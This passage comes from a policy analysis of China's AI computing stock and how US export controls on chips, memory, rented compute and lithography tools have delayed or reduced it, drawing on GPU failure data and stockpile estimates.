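Data centres provide a loose check on chip counts. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it using satellite images and public documents in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Epoch AI's directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, lists about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment.

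At that rate, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China would need about 3.8 gigawatts. Everlyn and her co-authors at the research firm SemiAnalysis count more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the country. That is enough for a total several times larger than Zakaria's, so it does little to confirm his figure. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on China's verified AI systems as a lower bound, because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden.

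### How much of the stock is beyond the reach of a new control

Even if a new control cut off all rented compute, China would keep the 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its soil, which are 64% of Zakaria's total. He estimates that the other 36% is rented. If the rest of his count is right, the rented share is between 25% and 50% using his range for rented chips, and 27% using King's low figure.

The rented chips may matter less for running a stolen model than their number suggests, because a thief might hesitate to load stolen weights onto servers that an American company owns and can inspect. Zakaria discounts them for a different reason, saying that the distance causes delays that make them unsuitable for large-scale training. This is doubtful, because the heavy data traffic in training is between chips in the same data centre. One of his readers argued that China's limits on sending user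 data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

H100-equivalents also understate how useful China's existing chips are for running models, because the unit ignores the H20's fast memory. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but their combined memory speed equals that of almost 1.8 million H100s. China bought those chips legally, and new export controls can't remove them.

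Most of the chips in China are also fairly new. By computing power, Zakaria's 1.8 million breaks down roughly as follows:

- **Bought before the October 2023 controls:** 12%, made up of A100s, A800s, H800s and a few AMD chips.
- **Bought or smuggled since the start of 2024:** 77%, made up of H20s, AMD's MI308X, smuggled chips and Huawei's Ascends.
- **No clear date:** 11%, from the other Chinese chipmakers.

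At least three quarters of this stock is therefore less than three years old as of December 2026. It will wear out soon only if AI chips have short lifespans.

### How often chips fail

Many of the errors that operators record are not permanent chip failures. One fault can stop a training run on thousands of chips, but the chip that caused it may work normally for years after a restart. The retirement rate should therefore count only permanent failures.

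The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 chip-years of operation by Titan's 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. Chips that shed heat better lasted longer.

Titan's chips sat in stacked cages with cold air blowing up from below. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke deliberately uses survival curves for the bottom cage, which was the best cooled, so Titan as a whole did worse. More than 95% of the chips in that cage survived three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the highest, which implies annual losses of less than 2% and up to about 8%, respectively.

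Titan's operators also carried out three rounds of rework on its GPUs, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, 2023) uses records of more than 30,000 GPUs on the same machine, so the operators must have installed over 11,000 replacements. Some of those probably replaced chips that still worked.

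Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied more recent hardware in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. Their main analysis covers 848 A40s and A100s in Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs, over 855 days from January 2022 to May 2024. They counted 63,253 errors, an average of about 75 per GPU, but the errors were very unevenly spread. Most were memory errors, and one faulty GPU produced 99% of the most common type.

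Few of these errors seem to have put a chip permanently out of use. Six GPUs had double-bit errors, which are memory errors that the chip can detect but not correct. Four GPUs, possibly including some of those six, failed to replace a faulty row of memory with a spare. Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced these GPUs, which would mean six to ten replacements in more than two years, or 0.3% to 0.5% a year. The true rate is probably higher, because the study didn't set out to count replacements and chips can fail in other ways. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time or less, which may have reduced wear.

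The study also has early results for 320 H100s, including ten double-bit errors and five failed memory replacements. Cui and colleagues consider both unusual enough to need further monitoring. The chips averaged only 20% utilisation, so the results are weak evidence about H100s under heavy load.

The best-known data on H100s under heavy load comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov describes a 54-day period in which Meta ran 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions, including 148 from GPU faults and 72 from faults in the chips' memory. Over a year, faults at that rate would equal about 9% of the number of chips, and Shilov triples this to get 27% over three years.

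The 9% figure counts every interruption as a dead chip, which is almost certainly wrong. On Delta, a reset or reboot cleared most faults. Failures may also be unusually common in a new cluster's first weeks, and most of Delta's serious memory errors occurred while its operators were still testing the system. Shilov thinks chips are instead likely to fail more often after a year in service. A single 54-day run isn't enough to show which is right, but 9% looks more like an upper bound than a central estimate.

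| Evidence | What it measures | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, coolest positions | Survival over six years | Under 2% |
| Titan, highest positions in the bottom cage | Survival over six years | Up to about 8% |
| Delta, A40s and A100s | Chips with serious memory faults | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Meta, H100s | Interruptions from faults in chips or their memory | 9%, if every fault killed a chip |

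A physical failure rate of 2% to 9% a year seems reasonable for planning. The worked example uses d = 0.1, which is slightly above that range, but this hardly affects the delay. If China received no new chips, it would lose 36,000 to 164,000 of its 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the first year.

Temporary errors also reduce usable computing power, mainly during training. Cui and colleagues estimate that each Delta server was available 99.5% of the time. In their simulation of a month-long training job that needs 800 GPUs at once, the operator needs 20% more GPUs as spares if each recovery takes 40 minutes, but only 5% more if it takes five minutes. A badly run cluster can therefore lose much more effective compute to interruptions than to dead chips. Interruptions matter less when running a finished model, because one server can fail without stopping the others.

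### The claim that chips last one to three years

Many articles state that AI chips wear out within three years. Shilov's article helped spread the claim, which came from a social media post by an anonymous investor. The post quoted an unnamed person, described as a principal architect at Google's parent company, who said that heavily used GPUs last one to two years, or three at most. Shilov couldn't confirm the person's identity.

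Goedecke traced the quote and concluded it probably came from a service that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Such a service rewards people for sounding confident. As he points out, an architect who knew Google's real failure rate could have given it.

More evidence suggests that chips can last for many years, though much of it is anecdotal. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server that used A100s, which Nvidia started making in 2020. Google has said that some of its own AI chips were still fully used after eight years. Goedecke found no sign that Summit, Titan's successor, had to replace its 27,000 GPUs between 2018 and 2024.

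Company statements like these can mislead, since Amazon could say "never retired" even if it had replaced many broken chips inside its servers. But the one-to-three-year claim is very probably false if it means that chips break that soon. If three years were the limit, every A100 from 2020 and 2021 would have failed by the end of 2024, and cloud companies would have been replacing them in huge numbers. China would also have lost its H800s by now, yet Corvino still lists them among the country's best training chips in 2026.

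### Why owners switch off working chips

It more plausibly describes when chips stop being worth running. Titan's operators replaced it with Summit because Summit gave them more computing for their money, not because Titan was broken.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that AI chips lose their value quickly. The price of renting an H100 fell from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025, when an A100 rented for $1.35. Where electricity is scarce, an owner can earn more by using it to run new chips instead of old ones. The article cites an index that rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips as about 25 times more efficient, a gap large enough that even a free H100 could be a bad use of power.

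This argument holds only if the owner can buy Blackwells, and US rules forbid Chinese companies to buy them. They can buy H200s with a licence, but King reports a cap of 75,000 per customer. Smuggled chips are expensive. Epoch AI lists one case in which about $50 million of chips sold for $103 million. Domestic chips aren't much of an upgrade either. By Zakaria's figures, a Huawei 910C has about 77% of the arithmetic speed of an H800 bought in 2023.

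Electricity is also less of a constraint in China, which Cottier and Bye describe as having abundant energy. Chinese owners therefore have less reason to unplug old chips to make room for new ones, and tighter controls would give them even less. Depreciation rates that suit American cloud companies, such as the 30% a year in Epoch AI's *GATE* model, are probably much too high for a country under a ban.

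### Repair without the manufacturer

Sanctions could shorten the physical life of chips by cutting off repairs and spare parts. Smuggled chips provide about a quarter of the computing power in China, and Nvidia wouldn't service them. Zakaria thinks it is unclear how easily other engineers could repair them. He also questions how much of this hardware is usable in large clusters.

Delta's records suggest that routine maintenance doesn't require the manufacturer's help. The university's own staff reset GPUs and rebooted servers, and the average repair took about 20 minutes. Chinese operators can presumably do the same.

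Titan's GPU survival figures are a less reliable guide to how long China's chips will last, because Titan's owners could rework circuit boards and install thousands of replacement GPUs. A design fault requiring repairs on that scale would be much more damaging to an operator with no access to the manufacturer. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* also shows that GPU survival depends heavily on cooling, which a buyer of smuggled servers may have to get right without help.

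AI servers usually hold eight GPUs, so without spare parts, one failed GPU can put seven working ones out of use. If 3% of GPUs fail each year and the failures are independent, a given server has a 22% chance of losing at least one within a year (1 − 0.97⁸). An operator that has to shut down the whole server after each failure could therefore lose up to 22% of its computing power in a year, but one that can move working GPUs from damaged servers into others would lose little more than 3%. Without Nvidia's support, an operator needs enough skilled technicians to salvage parts this way, and China has a large electronics industry to hire them from.

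A government could also try to reduce China's existing stock by forbidding Nvidia and AMD to service the chips they sold there legally. Those chips total 463,000 H100-equivalents. If their failure rate rose from 3% to 10% a year, China would lose an extra 32,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, less than 2% of the computing power in the country. Chinese-made chips provide half of that computing power, and their makers can keep repairing them as long as they can get the parts.

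## What happened after past restrictions on chips, memory and rented computing

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to finished chips, high-bandwidth memory, foreign-made dies and rented computing. Chinese companies could usually rely on a permitted substitute or a stockpile for the first year or more after a restriction began. The rule on rented computing, in force since 19 November 2026, disrupted business within days, but it has mostly affected computing power that companies were still planning to add.

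### Finished chips and their substitutes

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. About a month later, Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of the A100 with the same arithmetic speed but with links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 of 2023 was a similar version of the H100. Slower links make large training clusters less efficient, but Chinese companies could still buy as much arithmetic capacity as before, so b in the formula above was close to zero for a year.

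The October 2023 US rule banned the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits, but the ones already in China stayed useful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after the ban.

Nvidia's next substitute, the H20, reached Chinese buyers in the first half of 2024, after a gap of perhaps half a year. They then bought 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s, while the same number of H800s would have been equivalent to about 1.5 million. By that comparison, the rule cut the arithmetic capacity China could buy by 85%, while memory speed rose by about a fifth. This somewhat overstates the loss, because H800s cost more and companies would probably have bought fewer of them.

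DeepSeek showed the first signs of shortage when its founder complained about the chip ban in 2024 and the company limited users' access in early 2025. The limits came about 15 months after the rule, but they are weak evidence that it was working. DeepSeek's R1 model had just attracted a surge of new users, and the H20, which was still on sale, is well suited to serving them. DeepSeek could have run short even without export controls if it had underestimated demand.

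The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and approved them again in August. If Chinese companies would otherwise have kept buying about 100,000 a month, roughly their earlier average, the halt blocked 400,000 H20s. In computing power, that equals 60,000 H100s, or about 3% of the chips that Zakaria later counted in China. In memory speed, it equals about 480,000 H100s, so the loss was much larger for running models than for training them.

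The stop ended partly because China had cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that resuming Nvidia's sales was necessary to restart those exports, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). A rival that has just stolen model weights could also withhold exports to get chip controls lifted.

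A short ban does some damage, but only after a delay. With the worked example's inputs, a four-month ban causes no shortfall until month 6. The shortfall peaks at 14% in month 10, six months after the ban ends, and falls to about 6% by month 22. Buyers could reduce it faster by ordering extra chips once sales resumed.

### The H200s that Beijing kept out

Few of the H200s that the United States began to license in 2026 seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Nvidia held some licences but had stopped shipping H200s to China by November, according to *Jensen Huang is back*, an article in Singapore's Straits Times (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong while urging companies to buy Chinese chips.

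An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips have a third as much computing power as all the AI chips located in China, by Zakaria's count. By that measure, Beijing's refusal has so far deprived China of ten times as much computing power as the American halt to H20 sales did.

The earlier calculation assumed that ending legal imports would block about 25% of deliveries. If Nvidia is no longer shipping H200s, withdrawing the licences would block almost nothing.

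Beijing could also change its mind. If the 600,000 chips are still in Hong Kong, they are a reserve against a penalty. If China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents faced the control in the worked example, this reserve would replace the blocked deliveries for about seven months.

### Smuggled replacements

Some banned chips reached China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could power roughly 1.2 million H100s, or more H100-equivalents if many of the chips were newer and more efficient. Epoch AI's median estimate was lower, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but the SemiAnalysis figure is within Epoch AI's range and may include chips that arrived in 2026.

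The public evidence that servers are being smuggled into China is trade data. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Legal trade can also widen this gap, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan and shipped legally through Malaysia would appear in China's figure but not in Taiwan's.

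Prices are better evidence, because the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade figures average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues find that this average jumped in 2026. Smuggling therefore seems to have grown while Nvidia's legal sales to China were dwindling, which is consistent with smugglers replacing part of the lost supply.

### Memory and dies bought in advance

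BIS announced the controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of memory to China between those dates. The US government and the press had signalled the rule for months, and Samsung was willing to sell because it had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers.

China obtained about 13 million stacks in total, including earlier sales and other suppliers. Each of Huawei's 910C chips uses roughly eight stacks, so this was enough for 1.6 million chips. The 7 million stacks from the last month were enough for about 875,000 910Cs, more than all the AI chips Huawei was expected to ship in 2025. Those 875,000 chips would provide about 670,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, 11 times what the halt in H20 sales withheld in four months.

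In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that China would run out of foreign memory by the end of that year, about 13 months after the announcement. Their production figures suggest the memory could have lasted longer. They put Huawei's output at 507,000 AI chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so a 910B presumably needs half as much memory. On that assumption, Huawei would have used about 8 million stacks over the two years, leaving 5 million unused.

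Huawei's later shipments also suggest that the stockpile lasted longer. The IDC figures cited earlier show Huawei shipping 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026 alone. The forecast was that its output would fall that year, because China's main memory maker, CXMT, could supply only enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. If the chips shipped were all 910Cs made with stockpiled memory, the remaining 5 million stacks would have lasted until about July 2026, nearly 20 months after the announcement. The stockpile would have run out sooner if other Chinese chipmakers used some of it or some was wasted in packaging, and later if many of the chips needed less memory.

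The memory rule probably reduced Huawei's chip output before the stockpile ran out. According to the same report, Huawei could have made about 1,175,000 chips in 2025, instead of 805,000, if it had had enough memory for all its dies. The rule may therefore have cut Huawei's output by 31% in the first year. A shortage that large is hard to reconcile with 5 million unused stacks, unless Huawei was saving memory for later or much of it went elsewhere.

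China's requests in trade talks suggest that memory was the more serious shortage. Its negotiators asked the United States to relax the memory controls but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography tools. In October 2026, ServerNews reported that Epoch AI still considered the memory shortage the main obstacle to China producing more chips.

Smugglers also got around the memory rule. Two firms, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had high-bandwidth memory attached. SemiAnalysis exposed the scheme in 2025 and believes this trade then stopped, though other sources may remain.

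Huawei used intermediaries to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected these dies to run out by about June 2026, 17 months after the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025. TSMC's supply probably stopped a little before that rule.

| Stockpile | Size | Control | Stockpile lasts until | Delay |
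|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 2025 forecast | 13 million stacks | December 2024 | End of 2025 | 13 months |
| Memory, if Huawei's 2026 chips were all 910Cs | 13 million stacks | December 2024 | About July 2026 | 20 months |
| TSMC dies, 2025 forecast | 2.9 million dies | January 2025 | By June 2026 | Up to 17 months |

The loss of TSMC dies probably caused no shortage for Huawei. The Chinese foundry SMIC was on course to make enough dies for Huawei by the end of 2025, before the stockpile was due to run out. If a stockpile lasts until domestic factories are ready to replace a restricted part, the control may never cause a shortage of that part.

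The delays in the table cover only the time until chip factories lose output. Installation would add about half a year before that loss affected deployed compute.

### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent banned chips abroad. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

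The government announced a new rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies after it receives the chips also needs a licence. BIS decides on applications case by case.

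Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the chip rules. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. It applies to a single data centre, or to several that their operator has linked to work as one.

The combined memory of 750 H100s is about 60 terabytes, enough to hold dozens of copies of a stolen model with a trillion one-byte weights. The chips would take about five months to supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training V3. The rule would not stop a company from running a stolen model for a limited group, such as its own engineers. It would be a much bigger obstacle to serving millions of users or training a model at the 2026 frontier.

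Other provisions affect how much Chinese companies could still rent:

- **Existing services:** data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".
- **Chips in transit:** qualifying shipments already on their way get about 30 days to arrive.
- **Recommender systems:** chips that run commercial recommendations for online shops and social media are exempt.
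- **Risky destinations:** sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless they are for an American-headquartered company that meets the reporting requirements. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

The rule has a 90-day period, so it is not the instant cut-off assumed in the earlier calculation. The stated sanction is the loss of future chips, which is less of a deterrent to an operator that already has all the chips it wants. The exemption for recommender systems may be hard to police, since companies like ByteDance run both recommender systems and large AI models. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

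Chinese companies had some warning. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share a draft with industry as early as September. On 12 November, four days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were scrambling for overseas capacity, although growing demand could also explain that. The warning was less useful than it had been for memory, because companies can stockpile memory stacks before a deadline, but a rental contract signed early is still subject to the new licence requirement.

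The same rule also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

### The first weeks

Companies reacted before any existing service had to end. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on 17 November that Nvidia had told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. The next day Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that with less access to computing, a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he added. On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres.

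Lenders and suppliers also held back. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At the server prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, that sum would buy about 27,000 H100-equivalents. At least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four countries in the region. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and some could presumably end up with smugglers.

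The largest figure is the $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that SemiAnalysis is tracking as delayed or cancelled by the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That sum is difficult to convert into a number of chips, because cloud contracts also pay for electricity, buildings and profit. Delayed business may also return if BIS grants licences.

These reports show that a control on rented compute can stop investment in future capacity within days, but none describes a Chinese company losing chips it was already using.

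The best guide to the possible loss is a forecast the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made before the rule. It projected that Chinese companies would rent about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. According to ServerNews, the same forecast put China's total AI compute, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips, at 4.6 million and 8.8 million H100-equivalents on those dates. Rented compute would therefore supply 43% of the growth in that total in 2027.

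If the forecast was right and nothing replaced the lost rentals, the shortfall at the end of 2027 would be as follows:

| Outcome | Rented H100-equivalents | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 0% |
| Half the growth in rentals is lost | 1.9 million | 7.9 million | 10% |
| Existing rentals continue but don't grow | 1 million | 7 million | 20% |
| All rentals end | 0 | 6 million | 32% |

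A freeze on new rentals would cause a 20% shortfall about 13 months after the rule, even if no operator cut off an existing Chinese customer.

The forecast warrants some caution because the Institute for Progress was campaigning for tighter limits on cloud access, and a high forecast makes such limits look more valuable. The total also includes legal imports, which had largely stopped by November. However, the new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours could also reduce smuggling, and the table leaves out that effect.

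The loss would be very uneven. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank quoted by Kok and colleagues, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centres inside China. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent computing power from those rivals. If a start-up stole the weights, the rule could therefore hurt it much sooner than one would expect from the national figures, unless the government found chips for it.

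### Whether controls caused the shortages

China already had several shortages before the November rule could have affected supply. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, capped the number of new customers for its coding service after a surge in use. By November buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese-made chips, and according to Ho, SMIC was running at 98% of capacity.

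The Zhipu cap could easily have happened without controls. A popular coding service uses a lot of computing power, and developers outside China can also run short when demand jumps. The cap's timing roughly fits the forecast that memory would run out at the end of 2025, but a company would notice that shortage only once the missing chips were due to be installed, later in 2026.

Long waits for Chinese chips are stronger evidence. In an open market, a company facing a one-year wait for a Huawei chip would buy from Nvidia instead. But the Chinese government was also keeping out 600,000 Nvidia H200s while Chinese companies waited, so at least part of the 2026 shortage resulted from its policy rather than American controls.

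Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese developers' limited computing power to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Limited capital can't explain every case, because DeepSeek's founder said that money had never been the company's problem. It probably constrains small start-ups more than DeepSeek or Tencent. Controls can also reduce investment, as Alibaba's warning shows, so the two causes are hard to separate.

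Price gaps between China and other countries are better evidence that the controls caused scarcity than waiting lists or caps on new customers, because high demand raises chip prices everywhere, not just in China. In one smuggling case described earlier, buyers paid about double the price elsewhere, which shows that they wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get legally and had the money to pay for them. This is only one case, though, and part of the premium compensated the smugglers for their risk.

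The quality of the available chips also matters. Patel and colleagues found that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware. The delay is a loss of effective compute that would not show up in a count of H100-equivalents.

### The missing comparison

The dates when stockpiles ran out help estimate when a loss of computing power could begin. The size of the loss depends on how much computing power China would have had without the controls, which none of these records can show.

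Memory is the clearest example. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, compared with about 300,000 under the controls. That implies a loss of 94%, but both estimates are doubtful. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 already exceeded the lower estimate. The higher estimate would require about 40 million stacks of memory, at a time when the four largest AI chip designers were using about 90% of the world's supply. Without controls, Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia for that memory, so the true loss was probably well below 94%.

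The controls also overlapped. The US introduced new rules on memory, foundries and Nvidia's H20 chips between December 2024 and April 2025, and Beijing began discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips soon afterwards. Any of these measures could cause a fall in China's supply in 2026. Company statements aren't reliable enough to show which one did, because executives explaining slow progress to investors have a reason to blame Washington.

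The effect of the November 2026 rule will be easier to judge because the forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents came out only weeks before it. If a count at the end of 2027 finds 1.5 million, the implied shortfall in rented compute would be 46%. That figure would still depend on the accuracy of the forecast, and counting may become harder because companies that rent through intermediaries to avoid the rule will also try to hide their rentals from anyone counting them.

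## What happened after restrictions on chipmaking tools

Controls on chipmaking tools have been the slowest of the US chip controls to reduce China's computing power. They can only affect Chinese-made chips, which provide about half of the AI computing power in China by Zakaria's count. Chinese factories also bought many machines in advance and can use them for years if they can maintain them. The US Congress is considering a ban on spare parts and servicing, which could work faster.

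### From a blocked machine to a missing chip

A factory that can't buy new machines can keep running the ones it has, and can even expand for a while by installing machines it has in storage. Dexter (2026) reports in *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* that CXMT and YMTC, China's leading makers of working memory and flash memory, have bought lithography machines from ASML three years ahead.

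Once the stored machines run out, the factory loses the output that the next ones would have added, though that output would have taken time to arrive. Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. At the end of 2025, it was still starting production on only 5,000 wafers (silicon discs that are later cut into dies) a month for high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026.

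Reaching good yields, meaning a high share of working dies, can take even longer. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were in Huawei's phones by August 2023, but two years later Patel and colleagues still called its yields poor. If a company also needs a new factory building, construction usually takes 1.6 to 2.2 years according to *GATE*, though the company can order machines in the meantime.

The remaining steps are shorter. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the AI chip, which then has to be installed.

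| Step | Approximate duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Using up stored machines | Up to 3 years | Lithography machines at CXMT and YMTC |
| Getting useful output from a new line | 1 to 2 years | CXMT's high-bandwidth memory |
| Turning a wafer into a finished chip | 5 months | Epoch AI's production model |
| Installing the chip | 3 to 6 months | The range used earlier for finished chips |

If a rival had no chipmaking tools in storage, a ban on new ones would start to reduce its deployed compute after roughly two to three years. A three-year stockpile would extend that to five or six years, which fits a published forecast that tool controls imposed in 2025 would affect AI models around 2030. The delay could be shorter, because a production line needs many kinds of tool and expansion stops when any one kind runs out. A factory with three years of lithography tools but one year of etching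 tools could expand for only one year.

### Seven years without extreme ultraviolet lithography

The longest-running tool restriction concerns extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to SMIC. China has had to use the previous generation of machines, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV).

The finest line that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on the numerical aperture of its optics, a measure of how wide an angle of light they gather. The theoretical limit is:

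**finest line = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture**

An immersion DUV machine uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometres.

Factories can get past the DUV limit by exposing the same layer more than once, which is how SMIC makes its 7-nanometre-class chips. They print every second line, etch the pattern into the wafer, then print the lines in between. Two rounds roughly halve the spacing between lines, and four rounds can halve it again.

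Each extra exposure takes machine time. ASML's current flagship immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, so a machine printing a layer that needs four exposures finishes only about 80 wafers an hour. Most layers of a chip are coarse enough for one exposure, so the overall loss is smaller. Suppose a chip has 60 printed layers and 10 of them need four exposures each. The factory then needs 90 exposures per wafer instead of 60, and the same machines finish a third fewer wafers.

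Extra rounds also spoil dies, because every pattern has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. If each of the 30 extra exposures in that example ruined 1% of the dies, the factory would lose 26% of them. These figures are only illustrative, because SMIC doesn't publish its losses.

The EUV restriction had almost no effect on China's position in AI chips at first. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, without EUV. It used EUV for the H100 in 2022, and from then on the leading AI chips relied on machines that SMIC couldn't buy. Huawei could partly avoid the problem until about the end of 2024 by getting dies from TSMC through intermediaries.

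The limit is easiest to see in Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, which depends much more on SMIC. It has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 for the two in Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yields, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

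Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone-chip dies work. At the same defect density, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with 35% of dies the size of the 950's. The 950's smaller dies would therefore give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip would contain less silicon. A 950 counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents, compared with about 0.77 for a 910C. This comparison overstates the 910C's relative performance because the 910C can't run faster by using 8-bit numbers. Even so, a new flagship would normally be far ahead of the old one.

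So the restriction took about three years to affect which AI chips China could make, and seven years to show up this plainly in Huawei's products. It explains only part of the gap, because SMIC was just starting to make 14-nanometre chips in 2019, when TSMC was already selling 7-nanometre ones, and SMIC would have needed years to master EUV.

SMIC is likely to stay behind TSMC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that lead and doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

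### Attempts to replace ASML's machines

China has begun mass-producing its own immersion machines, as Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026). Reuters (2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a little-known state-owned firm, leads the effort. ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days.

Tom's Hardware puts Chinese output at five machines so far, compared with the roughly 130 immersion systems ASML deploys in a typical year. The Chinese machine can reportedly reach 7 nanometres through repeated exposure, but nobody has published its speed or alignment accuracy. A machine that prints fine lines slowly or often misaligns them would add little to SMIC's output.

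SMIC has been running a different domestic machine, codenamed Mount Everest, since September 2025. Some of this equipment still contains foreign parts. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the flagship machine in Huawei's effort to build up Chinese suppliers uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. If Chinese toolmakers still depend on diverted lenses, they can't expand production much faster than they can obtain more lenses.

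In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and no supporting evidence was public when Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) published *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. Even if the suspicion is right, one machine could help Chinese engineers with research but couldn't supply a chip industry.

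### Why memory limits Huawei more than dies do

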